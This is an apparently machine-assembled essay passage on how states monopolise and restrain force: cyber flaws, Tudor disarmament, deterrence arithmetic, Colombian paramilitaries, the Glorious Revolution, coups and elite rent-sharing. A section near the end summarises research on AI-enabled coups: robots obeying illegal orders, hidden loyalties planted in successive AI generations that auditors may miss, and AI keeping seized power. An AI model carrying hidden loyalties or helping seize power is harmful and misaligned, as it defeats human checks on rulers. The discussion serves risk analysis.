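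Distance barely weakens a cyber attack, so Boulding's gradient gives a weak country little protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled a contest in which a defender searches software for flaws to repair and an attacker searches it for flaws to use. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20 of them at random. The defender will have repaired about four of the attacker's 20, leaving about 16. If each side finds 50, the attacker has about 25 left, but if each finds 80, he has about 16, and if each finds them all, he has none. When the two sides use similar tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, which also helps the defender.

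When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, people still found flaws that automated tools missed. By 2026 AI systems could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, so attackers and defenders both search much harder than before. It is less clear that defenders can repair what they find. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws but repaired only 68 per cent. This favours attackers, at least for a while, including small groups that once lacked the skill. In the longer run it could favour large organisations that can check and repair all their software, while a small town's hospital or water company may leave known flaws open for years.

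AI also changes the fixed costs of force. Training a leading AI system is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, but running another copy is cheap. The system is therefore worth most to whoever has the computers to run many copies, as siege cannon were worth most to the king with 20 castles to take. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a prediction that armies may one day deploy billions of small drones. An army without soldiers would need no food or leave, so it would lose less strength over distance. All this increases the advantage of large powers. But models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and drone parts are for sale everywhere. A small armed group might therefore still make its district too costly to rule, as a walled town once could, though its opponent would have better models and many more machines to run them on.

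## Why the state's monopoly on violence holds

A walled town could defy a king because its people were organised and armed. Most people inside a settled state are neither, but they vastly outnumber the police. Medellín, Colombia, has 280 police officers for every 100,000 residents, or one for every 357, which is about the same as Los Angeles, according to *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024). Most of those officers are off duty at any given time. If all the residents broke the law on the same day, the police could punish hardly any of them. This almost never happens, partly because each resident expects the others to obey.

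### Disarming the lords

Late medieval English kings had organised rivals. Great lords kept castles and bands of armed followers, and in the second half of the 15th century they fought a series of civil wars over the crown. The Tudors won and ruled until 1603. According to Tilly, they broke up the lords' bands of followers, pulled down their fortresses, pressed them to settle quarrels without fighting, and discouraged tenants from helping their lords. The historian Lawrence Stone, whom Tilly quotes, considered this "royal monopoly of violence" the dynasty's greatest triumph.

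A king could disarm his lords without being stronger than all of them together, because he could take them on one at a time and each lord would rather leave the fighting to the others. In the contest formula with m at 2, a king with a strength of 40 beats a single lord with a strength of 10 94 per cent of the time, but loses to ten such lords together 86 per cent of the time. In 1507 Henry VII's judges fined Lord Bergavenny about 70,000 pounds for keeping 471 followers without a licence. He could never have paid it, so the debt left him at the king's mercy.

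The crown moved more cautiously on the Scottish border, where the Percy and Dacre families threatened the king but also kept out invaders. In France, Louis XIII's chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s and condemned duelling and private armies. Nobles could still raise armies in the civil wars of 1648–53. Until then, lords had regularly fought civil wars over who would govern for a child king. But when Louis XIV died in 1715 and left a five-year-old heir, no armed rising followed.

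Kings could not pay enough officials to reach every village, so they governed through local landlords and judges. They bought their cooperation with tax exemptions and honorific offices, which made these men's fortunes depend on the existing order. Later governments sent their own officials into local communities and set up police forces separate from the army. The police answered to the government rather than to a local patron, so a rebellious noble could not easily use them.

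### How a small force deters a large population

Once nobody else has an army, the police can outnumber almost anyone they confront. If 100 people resist separately, ten officers can confront them one at a time, with a 99 per cent chance of winning each fight by the same formula. But if the 100 resist together, 100 officers have only an even chance.

Punishment takes more time than winning a fight, since it requires evidence, courts and prison cells. Suppose 100 people could each gain 10 from a crime, a punished offender loses 100, and the state can punish only five people. If it picks five offenders at random, each offender's risk of punishment depends on how many others offend.

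| Number who offend | Risk of punishment for each | Average cost of punishment | Gain from the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 10 |

If 100 people could commit crimes, and crime is worthwhile only when more than 50 of them do, the same state with the same police can have either 100 offenders or none, and both outcomes are stable. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) finds that several outcomes arise naturally whenever an enforcer has to fix its resources in advance.

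The state can move from the bad outcome to the good one without hiring anybody. It numbers the 100 people and announces that it will always punish the five offenders with the lowest numbers. The first five people are then certain to be punished if they offend, so they don't. That leaves the five punishments for numbers six to ten, who don't offend either, and so on up to 100. If everyone follows this reasoning at the start, nobody offends and the state punishes nobody.

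The criminologist Mark Kleiman applied the idea to parking in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005). In his example, 1,000 commuters can pay 10 dollars to park legally or risk a 30-dollar ticket, and a single warden can write 100 tickets a day. If all of them park illegally, each pays an average of only 3 dollars a day in fines. But if the warden always starts at the front of the lot, commuters who park there get a ticket every day and begin to pay for legal spaces. The warden then reaches cars farther back, until the whole lot is under control. Hiring three more wardens would also work, and they could leave once most commuters had changed their habits. Kleiman (2009), *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, reports a proof by Kleiman and Beau Kilmer that a larger enforcement capacity can reduce the amount of punishment as well as the number of offences.

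When offenders act at different times, an enforcer can use that order to decide whom to punish. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2024) models people who gain from joining a movement only if enough others join. An enforcer able to punish just one person can stop them all by committing to punish whoever acts first, because then nobody wants to go first. Even without this commitment, it can stop them by reacting before a second person can join. If it reacts too slowly, early joiners encourage others and the movement grows.

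### Where the threat fails

The numbered list works only if people know the order, believe the state will follow it and expect the state to find out who offended. The punishment must also outweigh what each person gains from the crime. Five fanatics who do not care about punishment could use up all five of the state's punishments and leave the other 95 people free to offend. The state could prevent this by putting the fanatics last, because it would then punish them only after anyone else who offended, but it would have to know who they were.

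An organised group can defeat the list even if its members are not fanatics. If all 100 offend, the first five each lose 90 after counting their gain from the crime. The other 95 gain 950 between them, so they can compensate those five with 450 and still have 500 left. Mafia groups do something similar when they support the families of jailed members. This is another reason states put so much effort into breaking up organisations.

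Riots defeat it in a different way. Police often cannot tell who threw the first stone, so they must go back to arresting whomever they can catch. With the numbers in the table, someone who expects 60 others to riot faces about an 8 per cent risk of arrest and joins them. Someone who expects only 20 others faces a 24 per cent risk and stays home. A rumour that many people will riot can therefore come true because people believe it, and so can a rumour that the police are too few or too frightened to act. Kleiman warns against bluffing for a related reason. A bluff may work once, but if people discover that the state did not carry out its threat, the state will have to punish many more of them before they believe the next one.

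Police also depend on the public to tell them who did what. Suppose victims report half of all crimes and the police solve two fifths of those. An offender's risk of being caught is then 20 per cent. If victims report only a tenth, the risk falls to 4 per cent, as if the city had dismissed four fifths of its police.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

People who consider the state legitimate in Weber's sense, believing that it has a right to command them, are more likely to report crimes and less likely to commit them. If 60 of the 100 people in the example would obey even without a threat, at most 40 can offend. Each offender's risk of punishment is then at least 12.5 per cent, so offending is not worth the risk and the high-crime outcome disappears, even if the state punishes offenders at random. The social psychologist Tom Tyler argues in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025) that threats work only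 through the risk people perceive, and that other approaches are at least as powerful and cost less.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe defined legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm an authority's decisions. He thought other power-holders usually mattered more than the person subject to the decision. Suppose a judge orders a landowner to give up a field worth 100. If he refuses and the sheriff, the police chief and the bank back the judge, he will lose the field and pay a fine of 50. He will obey if he thinks the chance that they will back the judge is above two thirds, whatever he thinks of the judge. Tilly adds that other authorities are more likely to back one that controls a lot of force, because they fear retaliation and want stability.

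A ruler can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Governors and generals may keep a hated dictator in power by carrying out his orders, or bring down a popular president by refusing to. Stinchcombe's kind can disappear very quickly. The sheriff backs the judge partly because he expects the police chief to do the same, and if the two begin to doubt each other, neither wants to be the only one enforcing the judge's order.

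### Law that ordinary people enforce

Neighbours and customers can punish people too, if they agree on who deserves it. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) ask whether law could work without a central enforcer. In their model, people deter wrongdoing by collectively refusing to deal with the wrongdoer. Because people may disagree about what counts as wrong, they need an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not.

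Suppose a merchant gains 10 by cheating a customer, and loses 6 if one customer stops buying and 12 if two do. Only a joint boycott deters him. If one customer objects to late deliveries but the other objects only to faulty goods, the merchant can deliver late to the first and keep selling to the second. If there is a public rule against late deliveries, both know when to stay away. The second customer joins the boycott despite the inconvenience because the same arrangement protects her from faulty goods. She will keep taking part only if the rules are reasonably close to her own idea of fairness and apply to everyone. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal systems tend to have general, stable and public rules.

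Sentences of outlawry in medieval Iceland were public signals of this kind. A criminal conviction today is a similar signal when it leads employers and banks to turn someone away. According to Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast argue that governments cannot sustain the rule of law without a good deal of this private enforcement. The model is less convincing for violent offenders, because someone who refuses to deal with an armed gang may risk his life. It is better at explaining how a state can manage with few police than at showing that a state could do without them.

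### Homicide and police strikes

Homicide rates in Europe fell as states grew stronger. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that England had about 23 homicides a year for every 100,000 people in the 13th and 14th centuries, about 7 in the late 16th century and fewer than 1 in the early 20th. The medieval figures are rough because historians have to estimate local populations, but the fall is too large to be only a counting error. Most of it also came before modern surgery could save many victims.

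The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) that the growth of royal power caused this change. Nobles who could no longer make war on one another had to win favour at court, where self-control served them better than a quick temper, and other classes gradually copied them. The timing in England fits, since the Tudors were disarming the lords in the 16th century. But few usable counts survive from the 15th century, so the fall may have begun before the Tudors. Eisner also noted that Italian states had courts and officials early, yet their homicide rates remained high into the 19th century. The historian Randolph Roth gives more weight to whether people trust their government and consider it legitimate. England's rate had already fallen by more than nine tenths when London got its first modern police force in 1829, so the number of police cannot explain most of the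 change.

Police matter more over short periods, as in Montreal in 1969. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the Danish police force, and the country had no regular police until its liberation the following May. Reported robberies in Copenhagen rose roughly tenfold, while fraud and embezzlement, where victims usually know the culprit, hardly increased. When police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo stopped patrolling in February 2017, more than 120 people were killed in about a week, compared with the usual three or four a day. Yet the sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl found no consistent rise in reported crime during police strikes in 11 American cities. People may report fewer crimes when nobody is there to investigate, but the contrast with Brazil also fits the example of the 100 offenders. Removing the police does less harm if most people would obey the law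 anyway and few armed groups are ready to attack their rivals.

### When politicians leave armed groups alone

A state may choose not to disarm its rivals even when it can. In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos studied Colombia's right-wing paramilitaries, who formed a national federation in 1997 and decided around 2001 to influence elections. Suppose a president would win 100 votes elsewhere by clearing the paramilitaries out of a district of 1,000 voters. If they force 700 people there to vote for him and only 400 would do so freely, he would lose 300 votes in the district by clearing them out, so he leaves them alone. If 650 would vote for him freely, he would lose only 50, so he clears them out.

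In Colombia's Senate elections from 2002, the new parties that paramilitaries often backed gained about 16 percentage points more in the municipalities with the most paramilitary attacks than elsewhere. The gap shrinks to between 8 and 12 points after allowing for differences such as poverty and earlier voting patterns. In one town, a paramilitary leader put the councillors' names in a bag, drew two and threatened to kill them if his candidate lost. By May 2009 the authorities had investigated, arrested or convicted almost a third of the country's legislators for links with paramilitaries.

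Paramilitaries were also more likely to remain active where Álvaro Uribe, who won the 2002 presidential election, received more votes, especially where a conservative had done badly in 1998. The model predicts this, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on voting. Some voters may have moved towards these politicians willingly, and Acemoglu and colleagues found no direct evidence of a formal alliance between Uribe and the paramilitaries. Uribe later extradited 14 paramilitary leaders to the United States.

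Medellín shows that more policing does not necessarily drive out rival rulers. More than 350 gangs, known as combos, operate there, and Blattman and colleagues estimate that the gangs have about a dozen members for every police officer on duty. Combos sell drugs, settle disputes, punish thieves and often charge for protection. In a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, people in 31 per cent of low- and middle-income neighbourhoods described their combo as more responsive than the state.

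In 1987 Medellín redrew its administrative borders, leaving some blocks closer to police stations and municipal offices than similar blocks across the street. Over the next three decades, the city greatly expanded its security services. By 2019 gang rule was 23 per cent higher on blocks that the change had put 400 metres closer to these stations and offices. The increase came mostly in neighbourhoods with profitable drug markets. An earlier version of the study reports an experiment in which the city intensified its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, but gang rule did not decrease.

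Gang leaders explained that keeping the streets quiet gave police less reason to come and disrupt drug sales. They also claimed that residents would not inform on them if they governed well, but the survey did not support this. In neighbourhoods with profitable drug markets, residents' opinion of the gangs fell even as the gangs governed more.

The gangs are most careful to avoid homicides, which bring in specialised units from outside the neighbourhood. The state cannot punish every drug sale, but its reliable response to killings gives the gangs a reason to restrain their own members. According to one former prison gang leader, combos make deals with the regular patrols, and when public order breaks down, officers outside the deal arrive.

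## What stops the enforcer from breaking the rules

Medellín's gangs restrain themselves because the Colombian state can send in stronger units. There is no stronger body to punish the state when it breaks the rules, and adding one would only raise the question of what restrains that enforcer. Political scientists and economists have therefore looked at how rulers might be restrained by the people they depend on, such as subjects, lenders, commanders and ordinary soldiers.

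### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. In a simple version, there is a ruler and two groups, such as merchants (A) and landowners (B). The ruler stays in power unless both groups resist. Each group earns 10 a year, and a group that resists loses 1 whether or not the ruler falls. Now the ruler tries to take 4 from A.

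| | B resists | B stands by |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A 9, B 9, and the ruler falls | A 5, B 10 |
| **A submits** | A 6, B 9 | A 6, B 10 |

B does better by standing by whatever A does. A knows this and submits, so the ruler keeps the 4.

B has a reason to help A only if its choice affects later years. Suppose each group defends the other for as long as the other does the same. If B doesn't help, it saves 1 this year, but the ruler can take 4 from B every later year because A will no longer help. If w is again the weight given to next year, B does at least as well by helping when 4w/(1−w) is at least 1, which means w is at least 0.2. A ruler who expects the groups to defend each other leaves both alone.

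The ruler can also try to buy B's consent. If he gives B half of what he takes from A, B gets 12 by standing by and 9 by helping A resist. If B expects him to rob it next year, it will still refuse the money when w is at least 0.43. If B expects the payments to continue, it will take the money every time. With the same payoffs, the ruler may therefore respect both groups, rob both because neither expects the other to resist, or rob one while paying the other to stand by.

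Whether a ruler can get away with abuses depends on whether each group expects the other to resist. Suppose the ruler robs two groups, and resisting is worthwhile for one only if it thinks the chance that the other will join in is above a quarter. If bloodshed tripled the losses from resisting, that chance would have to be above three quarters. Few people could be that confident if they disagree about what counts as an abuse. Merchants may see a forced loan as theft while landowners see it as a wartime tax. A constitution that bans forced loans gives both groups the same rule for when to resist, and each knows that the other has it too.

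Such a constitution is self-enforcing only because people expect one another to act on it. The text alone does little to restrain a ruler. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, but nobody expected anyone else to defend those rights, and Stalin's Great Terror began within months.

### England after 1688

England's Stuart kings drove the Whigs, their main opponents, out of many town governments, and the rival Tories went along with it. Between 1686 and 1688 James II made the mistake of turning on his Tory supporters too, and the two parties joined to replace him with the Dutch prince William of Orange and his wife Mary. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the settlement that followed, known as the Glorious Revolution, made the government's promises believable for the first time.

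Lenders had good reason to doubt earlier promises. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but then refused to return the money, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. A king's concern for his reputation may be enough to make him repay in peacetime. Suppose a king owes 100 and would lose future loans worth 30 a year if he defaulted. If w, the value he puts today on 1 received next year, is 0.9, those loans are worth 270 to him and he repays. Kings most need to borrow during wars, but if a war gives him a one-in-three chance each year of losing his throne, w falls to 0.6, the loans are worth 45, and he defaults.

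After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent him money. It also controlled new taxes and audited his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

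Parliament's members were no more virtuous than the king, so they might have plundered in his place. North and Weingast reply that any group seeking a favour at public expense now had to win over both Crown and Parliament, and that the courts could block it. An earlier Parliament had also destroyed the royal administration that could have carried out seizures, in 1641.

Critics have disputed the dates. Sussman and Yafeh (2004), in *Constitutions and Commitment* (the same title, with a different subtitle), found that the extra interest Britain paid as a risky borrower stayed high for decades after 1688 and even rose. British rates moved with wars and with Dutch rates. The City of London's government was already borrowing at about 4 per cent around 1680. Other historians point out that Parliament had legal control of all taxes from 1660.

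Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts much of this but finds a sharp break in Parliament's control over revenue and debt. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could threaten to cut off rose from 7 per cent of James's annual income to 69 per cent of William and Mary's. In 1693 William also conceded that he could not issue new national debt without Parliament's approval. England had no long-term public debt before that year, and by 1715 it had almost £30 million.

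Cox adds that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. Charging an untrustworthy king more makes default more tempting, so lenders protect themselves mainly by lending him less, for shorter periods. The amount of debt is therefore better evidence than the interest rate, and it supports the view that 1688 made the crown more trustworthy. War with France explains why William wanted to borrow so much, but not why people lent to him.

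North and Weingast thought that the removal of two kings in one century helped hold the settlement together because it made the threat to remove a third believable. Cox thinks milder penalties did more. Deposing a king risks civil war, so Parliament might hesitate to do it over misspent money. Parliament could instead refuse the next grant of taxes, and it learned to use that threat to force out the king's ministers one at a time.

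The settlement also made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. According to Cox, this meant that a king who planned to crush Parliament would have to break the law early, giving his opponents time to organise. In 1688 James had more soldiers than William, but several of his senior officers changed sides and he fled.

### Why a ruler needs people who can depose him

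An army may desert a leader who does not keep his promises to its commanders. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks how a leader can get anyone to fight for him when he could save money by not paying them after winning.

In Myerson's example, an island yields its ruler 90 a year. A challenger arrives about once every five years, and each side has 30 captains, so each has an even chance of winning. A battle costs a captain 5, so he will fight only if winning is worth at least 10 to him. Allowing for delay and later battles, that requires pay of 2.5 a year. The ruler must therefore pay his 30 captains 75 a year, and he keeps 15.

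If the enforcer pays his captains, his position is worth 100 to him in today's money. If he cheats them, he can keep the whole 90 until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. He will cheat, and the captains, who can work this out, will not fight for him in the first place. Their threat to desert him later is too weak to stop him, because desertion doesn't hurt him until a challenger arrives.

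A leader's promise to pay his captains becomes believable if they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he pays. Giving them this power benefits him, since without it no one would support him. Myerson sees the royal court as the place where a king's supporters exercised this power. Courtiers met regularly, so they could all learn when the king had wronged one of them, and even an unexplained absence was a warning. In 1399 Richard II of England seized the inheritance of his cousin Henry Bolingbroke. Other lords also had inheritances to lose, and when Henry returned from exile with a small force, so many of them joined him that he took the crown.

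Meng similarly concludes in *Accessing the State* that institutions in modern dictatorships restrain a leader only if they give other members of the elite enough access to the state to become serious challengers.

This protects only the captains. The ruler in Myerson's example can still take what he likes from the islanders, and his captains expect him to, because it pays their wages. The captains also have little reason to let others join them. If they shared the 90 equally, each new member would reduce everyone's share, and in the example such a group settles at 18 captains instead of 30.

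### Armies and coups

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, even if the government rules well. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups removed more than two thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002. Rulers guard against coups by rotating officers, promoting relatives and setting up rival forces. *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell, 2016) argues that governments arm militias partly to protect themselves from their own armies.

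A general who overthrows the ruler must then face the ruler's enemy himself. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that the usual view overlooks this when it holds that a dangerous enemy makes the dilemma worse by forcing the ruler to build a bigger army.

Suppose an army has a strength of 3 and the palace guard has a strength of 1, so that a coup succeeds three times out of four. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present post is worth 0.4, and staging a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1. Whoever governs must then beat the enemy or lose everything.

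| Enemy's strength | Army's chance of beating the enemy | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When a strong enemy is at the border, it is not worth it for a general to seize the throne. A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can therefore find a mix of pay and resources that keeps the general loyal, though this sometimes means a weaker army.

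In this model, coups come from misjudging threats, not from the threats themselves. A coup becomes a risk when the general knows more than the ruler about the enemy's strength. A ruler who expects an enemy of strength 9 and builds an army of strength 3 is safe if the estimate is right. But if the enemy's real strength is 1, and the general knows it, he has strong reason to stage a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that find coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis. This fits the model, but leaders who already trust their armies may also be more willing to risk a war. The model also treats the army as a single actor. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to join whichever side will win, which is why plotters hurry to capture the radio station and announce that they have already succeeded.

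An army can betray a ruler without staging a coup. Paine stresses in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers may decline to stop a popular uprising, especially if they expect to keep their jobs under the next government. Egypt's army declined to stop the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak in 2011.

### People who refuse orders

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, but their special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned instead.

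Refusal fails if the ruler can find someone else to carry out the order in time. The next official in line did what Nixon ordered, though the outcry helped force Nixon from office the following year. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army cleared the streets, killing many people.

A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. If each participant has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of five people has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, but a plot of 100 has only a 13 per cent chance.

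Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people a ruler depends on. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. During a crisis, a head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. If their makers trained them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order that soldiers would refuse. Strikes would also lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. A ruler in this position would not need to pay captains or fear a court, and could later dispense even with the allies who had helped him.

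People other than a head of state could also pose this danger. An executive at a leading AI company might have its systems build a hidden loyalty to the executive into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until armies and ministries were using systems that had it. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems might also design new weapons or break into military networks. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

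An AI system could be better than a soldier at refusing to join a coup. Coups depend on soldiers obeying the plotters, and developers can train and test an AI system to reject such orders before anyone deploys it. But all copies of one system are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs at least eight of an army's ten battalions. If each human battalion decides independently and has an even chance of obeying, the plotters get enough battalions about 5 per cent of the time. If one AI system runs all ten and has the same even chance of obeying, they get enough 50 per cent of the time. If testing has cut the system's chance of obeying to 2 per cent, the country is safer than it was with human soldiers.

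Human battalions watch one another, so their choices are less independent than the example assumes. The example still shows how much depends on testing the AI system and on whether its controllers can retrain it afterwards. Telling an AI to obey the law may not be enough, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, and a plotter could feed the system false news.

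Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. If a coup needed ten battalions and two suppliers provided five each, both AI systems would have to obey. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that both did would be 25 per cent. Davidson and colleagues also want independent auditors to check the AI for hidden loyalties, although auditors with weaker AI than the company they inspect might miss them. Anyone who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it not to keep that power for itself.

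Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have long disagreed about whether any rules should be binding. The talks have centred on the laws of war, so any resulting rules may do little to restrain a ruler who uses such weapons against his own country.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-minded company or the AI itself. He concedes that ever larger and more expensive AI systems push towards concentration of control, but regards the outcome as a political choice. He attributes the United States' 250 years of survival to its checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents.

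Spreading AI among several companies and agencies would put them in the position of Weingast's two groups. Each could help stop another from seizing power, if they all agreed on what counted as a seizure. They could also divide the gains among themselves, as the ruler and the landowners did at the merchants' expense.

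## Peace by sharing privileges among elites

Myerson's captains can depose their ruler, but they all fight on his side. In many countries, armed men have always been divided among several clans, generals or party bosses, none able to defeat all the others. Olson's theory of settled rule starts after a single bandit has won, so it does not explain how such rivals stop fighting one another.

North, Wallis and Weingast (2009), in *Violence and Social Orders*, treat the state as a dominant coalition, a set of powerful people and groups whose agreement keeps the peace. Its members reserve valuable rights for themselves, and each would lose income if the agreement broke down. They call this a limited access order. They also call it the natural state, because they think nearly all societies larger than a band of hunter-gatherers have controlled violence this way. They estimated that 85 per cent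 of the world's people still lived in such societies. The rest lived in about 25 countries with open access orders, where any citizen may form organisations and compete under impersonal rules.

### How a privilege keeps the peace

Suppose two warlords live side by side. Neither dares to disarm first, because the other might kill him. They can still divide the land and recognise each other's right to what it produces. If a warlord's land yields 30 a year in peace and 10 in war, he loses 20 a year by fighting. This 20 is a rent, meaning income above what a person or asset could earn elsewhere. Each can see that the other would also lose a rent by fighting, so each has some reason to trust the truce even though both keep their weapons.

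Warlords need other people to produce and collect this income, so the coalition also includes priests, judges and merchants with their own privileges. One merchant may have the only licence to import salt. Another privilege is the right to form an organisation whose contracts the courts will enforce. A merchant without this right can't safely borrow large sums or hire distant agents, so he can't compete with the merchants who have it.

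Hall (2025), in *History in the Shadow of Violence*, a set of lecture slides, gives the condition for peace as a formula. A leader keeps the peace if

rent ≥ (chance of winning × prize) − cost of fighting

Suppose a leader has a 0.4 chance of winning control of a country worth 100, and fighting would cost him 15. He can expect 40 − 15 = 25 from a war. He keeps the peace if his rent is 30 but fights if it is 20.

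If two other leaders have chances of 0.35 and 0.25 and the same costs, they need at least 20 and 10. The three together need 55, and peace provides 100, so some division satisfies everyone, as in Fearon's bargaining model. But the division has to reflect each leader's strength. In 1307 Edward II of England made his favourite, Piers Gaveston, earl of Cornwall, a title that had belonged to members of the royal family. Gaveston had far less armed strength than the barons who resented him, and in 1312 some of them killed him.

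Leaders can also give themselves more to lose from war. If two of them marry into each other's families, or send sons to live in each other's households, a war puts their own relatives in danger. Suppose this raises the first leader's expected losses from fighting from 15 to 25. He then expects to gain only 15 from a war, so a rent of 20 is enough to keep him peaceful. The arrangement may not last, because a marriage alliance ends when either spouse dies, as the scholar Erasmus warned.

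### Why opening a market can start a war

Suppose the leader's rent of 30 comes from the only licence to import salt, and a reforming government lets anyone import it. Competition lowers the price. Customers gain 18 a year and the leader's rent falls to 20, so the country is 8 better off. But he can still expect 25 from a war, because the winner could close the market again and collect the old profits. He fights because 25 is more than the 20 he would get by keeping the peace.

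The customers could pay him 6 a year to keep the peace and still be better off than before the reform. But they would have less reason to pay him once he had sent his fighters home, which is the commitment problem. The new importers may also use their profits to hire guards or start a political party, so he has reason to attack before they grow stronger.

North, Wallis and colleagues (2007), in *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, use this reasoning to explain why reforms modelled on rich countries often fail in poor ones. Leaders sabotage the reforms to protect their rents, and many ordinary people resist because they would rather have a corrupt government than a civil war. The argument explains this resistance better than it justifies any particular monopoly. A leader who needs 25 to stay peaceful may be collecting 60, and the formula does not justify charging his customers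 the other 35.

### When power shifts

Suppose a newly discovered mine lets the leader hire more fighters and raises his chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. He now expects 45 from a war, so his old rent of 30 is no longer enough, and the other leaders have to give up something. North and colleagues use the term "double balance" for the match between how a society distributes military and political power and how it distributes economic privileges. New weapons, changes in prices or the death of a leader can upset this balance.

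Hall lists several reasons why leaders are slow to restore the balance. They can't be sure how strong the others have become. Privileges often belong to a particular person and are hard to transfer. A group that has just become powerful may have no organisation to bargain for it.

In Congo, a peace deal created a government in 2003 with one president and four vice-presidents, two of them from rebel movements. One of these two, Jean-Pierre Bemba, lost the presidential election of 2006. This ended his privileges at the top of the government, but he still had several hundred armed guards and could fight. When the government tried to disarm them in March 2007, the fighting killed several hundred people in the capital and Bemba left the country.

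### Fragile, basic and mature orders

Limited access orders include some of the most violent countries in the world and some that have been stable for decades. North and colleagues divide them into three broad types. In fragile orders such as Congo or Somalia, each faction has its own fighters, and the coalition may collapse at any time. Most leaders doubt the rules will survive the next change of government, so they don't invest in anything that depends on those rules.

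Basic orders, such as North Korea and Cuba, have a durable state but hardly any independent organisations. Anyone who wants to run a large farm, factory or newspaper has to do it through the government or the ruling party, because the rulers see independent organisations as possible rivals.

Mature orders, such as Mexico and India, allow many private organisations but still restrict who may compete with them. In Mexico, revolutionary generals fought over the presidency in the 1920s, and in 1928 an assassin killed president-elect Álvaro Obregón. The next year former president Plutarco Elías Calles brought regional bosses and generals into a single party, which held the presidency under various names until 2000. Each president served one six-year term, so rivals could wait their turn. Business owners who supported the party received protection from competitors. In 1990 the government sold the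 national telephone company, Telmex, to a group led by Carlos Slim and kept competitors out of its long-distance business for about six years.

Private organisations can make a government's promises more believable, because they can withdraw money or support if it breaks them. The 2007 paper also uses "double balance" for this relationship between private and public organisations. But countries can move back towards basic or fragile orders. North and colleagues describe Germany in 1913 as close to open access, and the Nazis later turned it into something nearer to a basic order.

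*In the Shadow of Violence* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2013) collects studies of Congo, Mexico and several other countries. Mexico's record supports the book's idea that shared privileges can end a cycle of coups. It is weaker evidence that privileges alone ended the coups, because Mexico's governments also cut the army's budget and moved officers between regions so that they could not build local followings.

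### Leaders who stay outside

North and colleagues assume that armed leaders want to join the coalition. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) drops this assumption. In its model, each leader chooses between joining the coalition and becoming a warlord. Coalition members respect one another's territory and together set a tax rate as Olson's stationary bandit would, while warlords take everything they can, like roving bandits. Leaders switch between the groups until those in both earn the same.

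In the simplest version, which the same economists set out in *The economics of the limited access order* (2015), the number of coalition members for each warlord is

(q × t)^(1/(1−m))

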